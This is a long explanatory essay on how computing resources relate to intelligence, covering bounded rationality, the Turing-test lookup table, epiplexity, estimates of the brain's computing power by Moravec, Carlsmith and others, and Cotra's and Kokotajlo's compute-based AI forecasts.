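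Limits can also change which strategy is best. Two players who face the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds would both gain by cooperating. But each does better by betraying the other in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With unlimited compute, constant betrayal is the only stable outcome. Both players could do better with less compute. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can sustain almost full cooperation, even if they have enough memory to count the rounds.

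### The table that can hold a conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Suppose a programmer made a table of every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each one. A program could pass the test by looking up the conversation so far and printing the reply. Few people would say this program was thinking. The philosopher Ned Block and others have discussed versions of this case.

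*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses the lookup table to answer people who believe that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no program could match human mathematicians. But people judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a finite amount of information, which Aaronson generously put at no more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits. The table is therefore finite, and a program that passes the test must exist. Anyone who still thinks that passing is impossible in practice has to argue that every such program would need too much time or memory, or would be too hard to find.

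The table needs too much memory. If each character can be one of 30 symbols, there are about 10<sup>1,477</sup> possible conversations of 1,000 characters, and every extra character multiplies the number by 30. This is called exponential growth. With polynomial growth, by contrast, doubling the length of the conversation might quadruple the work. Someone would also have to fill in the replies, and the table provides no method for doing that.

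A program small enough to build would have to handle sentences that nobody had stored. It seems unlikely to manage this without general concepts and some ability to learn and reason. Critics of the philosopher John Searle made this point in reply to his argument that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They said Searle had led people to imagine a program as simple as the table, which could never exist, and that a compact program would need much of what we expect in a mind.

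Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but did not endorse it. It implies that two programs could behave identically and yet only the efficient one would be conscious. He made the more modest claim that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth is often more informative than the difference between finite and infinite. Unlimited compute would remove many of the differences that we associate with intelligence. Finding the solution to a Sudoku puzzle would be no harder than checking one, and anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win.

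Aaronson saw no compelling evidence, though, that human-level conversation requires exponential resources, and little hope of proving the matter either way. He also mentioned the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case, a brain-scale computer could run an AGI that people could never write. Evolution did produce the human brain in about four billion years, but complexity theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate how long such a search should take.

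Complexity theory also does not show that AI must remain weak. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the famous results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is one of these problems, yet programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. They have also found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. An agent that settles for a very good answer can avoid most of the computation needed to find a perfect one.

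### What a limited observer can learn

Limited compute also affects how much there is to learn from data. The two standard measures of information are Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process. Neither depends on how long a computation takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three results that follow from leaving out computing time and seem to conflict with experience.

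The theory implies that a fixed procedure can create only a trivial amount of new information. But DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, and by playing against itself it acquired megabytes of superhuman chess knowledge. An observer with unlimited compute could have derived that knowledge from the rules.

Classical information theory also implies that the order in which someone receives information makes no difference to the total. In practice, the order can matter. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard. Language models also predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.

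Finally, predicting data well can require a skill that the process generating the data did not use. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader trying to predict the book has to work backwards from the clues. The theory suggests instead that there is nothing to learn beyond the process that generated the data, because it implies that no model can predict the data better than that process.

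Finzi and colleagues don't dispute the theorems. Their explanation is that a limited observer is in a different position, and they propose measuring information relative to the compute available. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)] }

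|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure that an observer with time T can learn. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

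A pseudorandom generator shows how far the two kinds of observer can differ. It is a short program that stretches a random seed of perhaps 256 bits into a much longer sequence, such as a million bits. An observer with unlimited compute can try every seed until one reproduces the sequence, so for that observer the sequence contains only a few hundred bits of information plus the length of the program. Finzi and colleagues proved that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the sequence contains almost a million bits of randomness and practically no structure. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist. Modern cryptography makes the same assumption, but nobody has proved it.

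Researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much the prediction error falls and for how long. Random data produce no improvement. A simple pattern produces rapid improvement that soon stops. Data with a lot of learnable structure keep the network improving for longer, so the network stores more information.

Their clearest experiment used cellular automata, rows of black or white cells that all update at once by a simple rule based on each cell and its two neighbors. The networks received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving with more training. The three programs that generated the data were almost the same length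 and took the same amount of compute to run.

Finzi and colleagues also trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder task were much better at judging which side was ahead.

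In a comparison of three kinds of data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Text's high epiplexity might help explain why training on it gives models such broadly useful abilities, but high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task. For a fixed dataset, estimated epiplexity levels off as compute increases, so a developer would need more data to provide more structure.

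More compute can even reduce the amount of structure there is to learn. When networks had to predict rule 54 many steps ahead directly, without computing the steps in between, they apparently learned to recognize moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably by learning the simple rule and applying it repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual, because more compute should reveal more structure in most natural data. But they accept that an observer with vastly more compute might simulate the laws of physics directly. Such an observer could predict the world without many of the concepts that people need to understand it.

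### How much of the dispute is about a word?

Legg and Hutter argued that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every real system has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, somebody might invent a vastly more powerful computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

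Wang requires only that an intelligent system cope with too few resources. The rat is a good objection to defining intelligence as performance per unit of brain, but not to his definition. In *Intelligence under restriction* he replied that every theory leaves things out, but a theory that omits a defining feature of its subject is no longer very relevant to it. He added that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources.

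Defenders of AIXI consider it enough that the theory provides an upper limit against which to compare real systems. Russell and Subramanian's formula is compatible with this view, because someone could use the Legg–Hutter score as V and look for the program that scores highest on a given machine, as long as the test environments don't wait for the agent to finish thinking. But the upper limit wouldn't help anyone find that program. In the mail example, the designer of the slow machine could know that C is the most accurate procedure and still not know to use B.

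Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "intelligence". Both sides would predict the same behavior from the exhaustive chess program or the conversation table, but they disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Both can appeal to ordinary usage, since people don't normally call exhaustive search intelligent, but they also don't consider a clever person less intelligent for having a large brain. Wang treats a working definition as a choice of research goal, and thinks that progress toward one goal need not be progress toward another. If AGI is defined by human-level ability, a machine that reached that level by brute force would qualify, and Wang's definition can't show that such a machine is impossible.

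The factual disagreement is about how to do the research. Wang expects a design that starts by assuming plenty of compute to be wrong for a real machine, while advocates of unbounded analysis expect their approach to provide ideas that designers can adapt. The results on repeated games and epiplexity partly support Wang, because they show that resource limits change both the best strategy and what is worth learning, but they don't show that designers have to consider those limits from the start. Wang accepts that definitions based on general principles, like his own, won't convince most people until someone uses those principles to build a system that is widely recognized as intelligent.

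## Estimates of the computing power of the brain

The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts. Whatever amount of computing it takes to do what the brain does would be enough for AGI, given the right program, though a better design might need less. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could replace the steel without learning whether 50,000 would be enough.

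### McCarthy and Moravec

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the workshop that gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

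John McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He saw heavy use of computing as a sign of poor understanding. For example, he argued that if a chess program needs millions of times as much calculation as a person to play equally well, its designers don't understand how people play.

Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford, where McCarthy ran the AI laboratory, took the opposite view. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued that computers were about a million times too weak, and that this was a major reason for the field's disappointing progress. He thought researchers were looking for shortcuts without any evidence that shortcuts existed. He compared this to trying to design the perfect airplane from first principles without a decent engine, and wrote that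 "with enough power anything will fly". He also thought intelligence might be easier to design than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. The octopus, for example, can work out how to uncork a bowl to get at a lobster, though its last common ancestor with us was something like a hydra.

Moravec reached the figure of a million in two ways. First, he compared vision with image processing on the PDP-10, the laboratory's computer. The optic nerve has a million fibers, so he treated each view as a picture of a million points. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he estimated that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each picture, and it handles ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Second, he assumed that the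 brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off 1,000 times a second, which gives 4×10<sup>13</sup> changes per second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10 managed about 10<sup>7</sup>.

McCarthy replied within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, 1,000 times what Moravec was asking for. He called Moravec's statement that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions "simply false". Using Moravec's numbers, he calculated that if a full analysis of one picture took 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, the PDP-10 could finish it in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to make a computer see, he could have demonstrated it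 on one picture.

This argument is good and applies well beyond vision, because a machine too slow to be useful can still show that a program works. But the argument assumes that somebody has the program. A researcher who has to try a thousand versions to find a good one would need years of computer time at two days per picture. Moravec wanted more power mainly to compare competing methods by experiment. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. Moravec later made a small concession too, writing in *Ripples and Puddles* that the view that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, though it was "preposterous for sensing".

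### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec later built his estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well. According to an excerpt from his 1998 book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

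The second multiplication is the weak step. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second when he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size. His 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* checks the higher estimate, based on size, against chess. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3×10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, about 1/30 of that estimate, and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. He may be right, but someone with an estimate ten times higher could as easily have found 1/300 plausible.

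In 1999, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts of AI, multiplied 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by 200 calculations per second each to get 2×10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. Carlsmith reports several later estimates by Kurzweil. One scaled up a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, that needed about 10<sup>4</sup> calculations per second for each neuron. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that comes to 10<sup>15</sup>. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, Kurzweil allowed up to 10<sup>19</sup>.

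### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the most thorough study of the brain's computing power for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, after talking to more than 30 experts. He tried four ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

The *mechanistic method* adds up the computation needed to model the signals that pass between brain cells. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The calculation goes as follows:

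- The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
- A typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- The simplest model of an arriving spike adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron. This takes 1 FLOP. Allowing 100 FLOP leaves room for more complicated chemistry and for some kinds of learning.
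- The total is therefore between 10<sup>13</sup> × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also included the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, which takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron in common models. Multiplied by 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this gives the same range. He assumed a far lower firing rate than Kurzweil's 200 per second because spikes use a lot of energy. One study calculated that if each neuron in the cortex averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

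The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is an example. Carlsmith gave it a range of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, depending on whether one scales by size, neurons, synapses or energy. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output in more detail gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

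Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from image recognition, as described in his shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. A network that sorts ten pictures a second into categories uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. He assumed that matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, and that this job occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith called the factor of 100 and the 1% of the visual cortex "very made-up", and changing them gives estimates as low as 10<sup>13</sup> or as high as 3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

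The *limit method* uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 7×10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits, so it could perform at most about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 10<sup>19</sup> with current designs for multiplication circuits. This would be a firm upper limit if the brain worked like an ordinary computer. Carlsmith thought imitating the brain was unlikely to require more than this, but he pointed out that the brain could in principle do something that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to imitate.

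The *communication method* estimates the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information, assuming that a well-designed system balances moving information with processing it. Comparing the brain with a V100, a 2017 AI chip, suggests at most 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, while comparing it with supercomputers suggests 10<sup>16</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith had not checked these figures and put little weight on them.

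| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional | Retina, edges and motion only | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional | Retina, detailed network models | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Functional | Image recognition | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup>, middle 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |
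| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 10<sup>19</sup> to 7×10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | Movement of information | At most 10<sup>14</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith relied mostly on the mechanistic method and did not give a separate best guess for each method. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

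These estimates rest on a very incomplete understanding of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. So nobody had shown, even for a worm, that a model of spikes and synapses captures everything important. The estimates also depend on how often a simulation has to update each synapse. If it has to update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, the total starts at 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second before allowing for complications.

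The count could also be much too high. Carlsmith imagined applying the mechanistic method to a V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2×10<sup>10</sup> transistors and ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A transistor mostly does a small part of some larger operation, and the same may well be true of a synapse. The brain also seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity, which a computer could store as one number. Carlsmith found the reasons for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, but he warned that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned the same way.

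### An estimate a million times higher

In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that estimates like Kurzweil's left out most of what neurons do. Carlsmith puts Dettmers's own estimate at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Dettmers called it a lower bound because it ignored the proteins and genes that also process information inside the cell. He concluded that superhuman AI was unlikely to transform the world this century.

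Most of the difference comes from dendrites, the branching fibers on which a neuron receives its signals. In Kurzweil's model they are passive cables that carry signals to the cell body. But experiments had shown that dendrites also produce spikes, which can strengthen or block other signals. Dettmers therefore treated each neuron as a small image-processing network with several layers instead of a device that adds up its inputs. Later work gives this some support. In 2020 a team found that an artificial network needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to reproduce the output of one realistic simulated neuron. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that also comes to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

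Carlsmith gave this result little weight, because the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Dettmers also thought that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation. It has about 80% of the neurons but uses less than 10% of the energy, and some people born without one reportedly have only mildly impaired intelligence.

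Energy use is another reason to doubt the figure of 10<sup>21</sup>. It is about the most that the limit method allows for 8-bit arithmetic, so a brain that worked like a computer would have to be almost perfectly efficient to reach it. Yet a single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Dettmers could reply that chemistry does with little energy what a computer can imitate only with many operations, and these figures don't rule that out. But then 10<sup>21</sup> would measure the computing power needed to imitate the chemistry, and a program that did the same job another way might need far less. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating the brain could take from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, depending on whether the model stops at groups of neurons or goes down to single molecules.

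### How many brains fit on a chip?

Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, which is a fair figure to use because Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit precision would be enough for modeling synapses. His central estimate for the brain is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so by that estimate one chip has about the raw speed of two brains.

Lee puts the capacity of the largest data center of 2025 at more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so 20 runs would take about 4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Over the roughly 2.6 million seconds in a month, that is about 1.5×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

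| If a brain needs | One H100 equals | The largest site of 2025 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 200 brains | 15 million brains |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 2 brains | 150,000 brains |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 1/50 of a brain | 1,500 brains |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 1/500,000 of a brain | About 1/7 of a brain |

Both columns understate the hardware of late 2026, because the H100 dates from 2022 and companies have since introduced faster chips and built bigger sites. Unless the brain needs something close to Dettmers's figure, the leading AI companies have had enough raw speed to run a brain-like program for years. If one of them can't build AGI, the reason is probably not that its chips are too slow to run it. If someone wrote a program that needed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, its owner could run many copies almost immediately.

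Moravec's hardware forecast did well by this standard. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls predicting that by about 2020 or 2030 a $10,000 computer would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, which was then his estimate for the brain. In 2020 a V100 cost about that much and was ten times as fast. Nobody could make it think like a person, though, which is roughly what McCarthy would have expected. McCarthy's claim is harder to test. The PDP-10 performed about a million instructions per second, so a human-level program for it would have to run on one ten-millionth of the computing power at the low end of Carlsmith's main range. The brain estimates don't give a minimum, so they can't rule that out, but they offer no reason to expect it either.

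### Could AGI run on a gaming computer?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AGI might work, has argued that the right algorithm would need very little hardware. He considers 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what AGI would need to run. That is about the speed of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowers the top of the range to 10<sup>14</sup> per second. He then argues that a program would not have to copy the neurons one by one. The brain may represent an idea by activating a random-looking set of cells from a huge pool, whereas a programmer could give the idea a serial number. About 100 neurons form a closely connected unit called a minicolumn, and a programmer who knew what it does could write that function directly. Neurons are also so slow that the brain can't use methods that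 take many steps in a row, but a chip can.

As a check, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guessed that running GPT-3 twice does about as much useful thinking as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds, with a tenth of the computation. One critic redid the calculation and found that the two use about the same amount of computation, given the uncertainty. By either estimate, the brain doesn't seem to get dramatically more thinking out of each operation than an artificial network does.

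Several people with experience of AI hardware objected that counting FLOP makes the problem look too easy:

- **Sparse connections.** Graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Most neurons are not connected to one another and most are silent at any moment, so a grid representing the brain would consist mainly of zeros. The critic who redid Byrnes's sum put the real requirement at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.
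- **Memory speed.** If the card has to fetch one byte from memory for each operation, it needs to move 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second. An RTX 4090 moves about 10<sup>12</sup>, so the job would take 100 cards.
- **Memory size.** At one byte per synapse, a brain with 68 trillion synapses needs 68 terabytes. A computer engineer worked out that this would take nearly 1,000 data center chips, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. Carlsmith, who assumed more synapses, put it at 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

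Byrnes replied that the brain's knowledge would fit in much less space than its wiring, and asked what all those terabytes of information could be about. His critics answered that spare capacity may allow people to learn from so little data. By one estimate, the brain learns language from about a hundredth of the text GPT-3 needed. A larger network can generally learn more from each example.

The objections are strongest against a program that copies the brain's wiring, but Byrnes has in mind one that does the same job differently. Nobody can say how much memory that program would need without knowing what it is. Even if the critics are right, the hardware needed rises from one gaming card to something like 1,000 data center chips, which is still a small part of a large site. The hardware needed per copy could be lower still. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, suggests that about 1,000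 chips could run about 1,000 agents if the agents all shared one brain-sized network, which would have to be stored only once. *Brain Efficiency* also argues that what is missing is knowledge of the algorithm.

### The cost of finding the program

All of these figures are for running an existing program, and training one takes far more compute. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself. Forecasters have used Carlsmith's figures as one input to estimates of how much compute it would take to train an AGI, but those estimates also depend on many assumptions about how the training would work.

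Carlsmith separates the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks from the computing power needed by a program that people could actually find. The most efficient program might be one that no engineer would think of and no training method would reach, and a program that is easier to find might need far more computing power. Moravec argued for raw computing power mainly as a way to help find programs. He expected faster machines to let researchers try more ideas, and he thought that inefficient early programs could help design their own replacements. Modern training partly achieves what he wanted, because it uses computing power and data to produce software.

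The brain's speed doesn't show how long that search should take. Dettmers counts more neurons and more synapses in a child's brain than in an adult's, so by most of these methods the child's brain should need at least as much computing power. Yet the child still needs years of experience to be able to do an adult's job.

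## Thought experiments with old algorithms and far more compute

Two AI forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, used similar thought experiments to try to estimate how much compute it would take to find an intelligent program. Both imagined that people had far more compute but only the algorithms of 2020. Cotra asked how much compute they would need to reach a given result, while Kokotajlo picked an amount of compute and asked what they could build with it. Holding the algorithms fixed separates the effect of more hardware from the effect of new ideas.

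Both were interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AGI that was cheap to run would probably qualify, and a narrower system might too.

### From one brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute researchers would need to train a transformative model if they had only the methods of 2020 and a few years to work out the details. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used six reference points from biology, which she called anchors.

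Three of the anchors assume a neural network much like those of 2020, but about as powerful as a brain. Cotra calculated the cost of training it as:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience. Cotra started from a brain estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and assumed that a model designed by people would need ten times as much, or 10<sup>16</sup>.

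N is the number of training examples. Larger networks need more of them, so Cotra first estimated the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Existing networks had a fairly steady ratio of calculations to parameters, which suggested about 3×10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. She then estimated N by extrapolating from past training runs, where the number of examples grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

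H is the horizon, the amount of experience in one example. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a model learning how to master new skills might have to practice one for months before anyone could tell how well it had done. The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

With a typical horizon of 32 seconds, her median estimate was 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which implies around 30 trillion examples. With a typical horizon of a year, it was 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. A year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds, which accounts for most of the difference.

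| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting minutes to days | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
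| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting hours to years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor comes closest to the way people learn. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. That was about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold because machines learned much less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, for example, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of practice. She still thought the anchor unlikely to be right, because companies could already have afforded training runs not far below this level and would have made a fortune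 if those runs had worked. She therefore gave less weight to amounts of compute that were already within reach, which raised the anchor's median to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, far less than a description of the brain's wiring would take. Evolution searched among compact recipes for brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra doubted that they could find such a recipe quickly. By the same logic, training a model to learn new video games as well as a person does should have cost only about $2 million, but nobody had such a model.

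### Evolution as a very long search

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying three rough numbers. Animals have had neurons for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, and she assumed an average population of 10<sup>21</sup> creatures, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. The product is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. This excludes the computation for simulating the animals' environment, which a developer repeating the process would also need.

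Evolution is the closest thing to a demonstration that a blind search with enough compute produces general intelligence, since it had no designer and no theory. But this evidence may be biased, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Suppose it happens on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Its inhabitants would see a history just like ours, but a developer who repeated the process once would almost certainly fail. Success would take a trillion attempts on average, or 10<sup>53</sup> FLOP based on Cotra's estimate.

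Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that might get around this problem, including cases where evolution produced similar abilities more than once. One example is the octopus, which Moravec admired. People could exist without clever octopuses, so our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find any. Their intelligence is therefore evidence that evolution can produce considerable intelligence from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show how much luck was needed to evolve the first nervous system, or to get from apes to people.

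Cotra's figure doesn't correct for this bias, but her confidence that 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be enough rested mainly on the finding that training a network was vastly more efficient than evolution. She estimated that AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than animal brains use in one second. She also expected designers to improve on nature by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability.

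Her combined estimate put about half the probability below 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. She then forecast when someone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay about the report, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A trillion times more

In *Fun with +12 OOMs (orders of magnitude) of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that a fairy visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and data connections to match. Over the next few years, AI researchers have the same ideas as in real life, but they can use 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP on projects like AlphaStar or GPT-3, which actually used 10<sup>23</sup>. Performing 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP in a year would take about 1.6 trillion H100 chips running at full speed.

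Kokotajlo described five projects they could try:

- *OmegaStar* is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to the size of a human brain. It practices each of the 30,000 games in an online store for as long as AlphaStar practiced StarCraft, which takes about 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. With the rest of the budget, it learns to predict text, images and video.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* starts with a language model of 10<sup>17</sup> parameters, almost a million times as many as GPT-3, trained on all the world's text, audio and video. People then build programs in which many copies of the model divide up a task, check one another's work and search the web. An artificial evolution runs 50,000 of these programs for 50,000 generations and keeps the best.
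- *Crystal Nights* repeats evolution in a virtual world. The budget is a million times too small by Cotra's estimate, so the designers take shortcuts. They start with large-brained animals, make big brains cheap to maintain, and scatter monoliths around that hand out food to any creature that solves a puzzle.
- *Skunkworks* designs machines by trial and error in simulation. Each simulation uses a million times more compute than engineers could afford before, and the search tries 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations. NASA had already flown antennas designed by a similar search. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair designed by a contractor.
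- *Neuromorph* copies a scanned human brain as well as possible and fills in the gaps at random. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, with adjustments after each generation.

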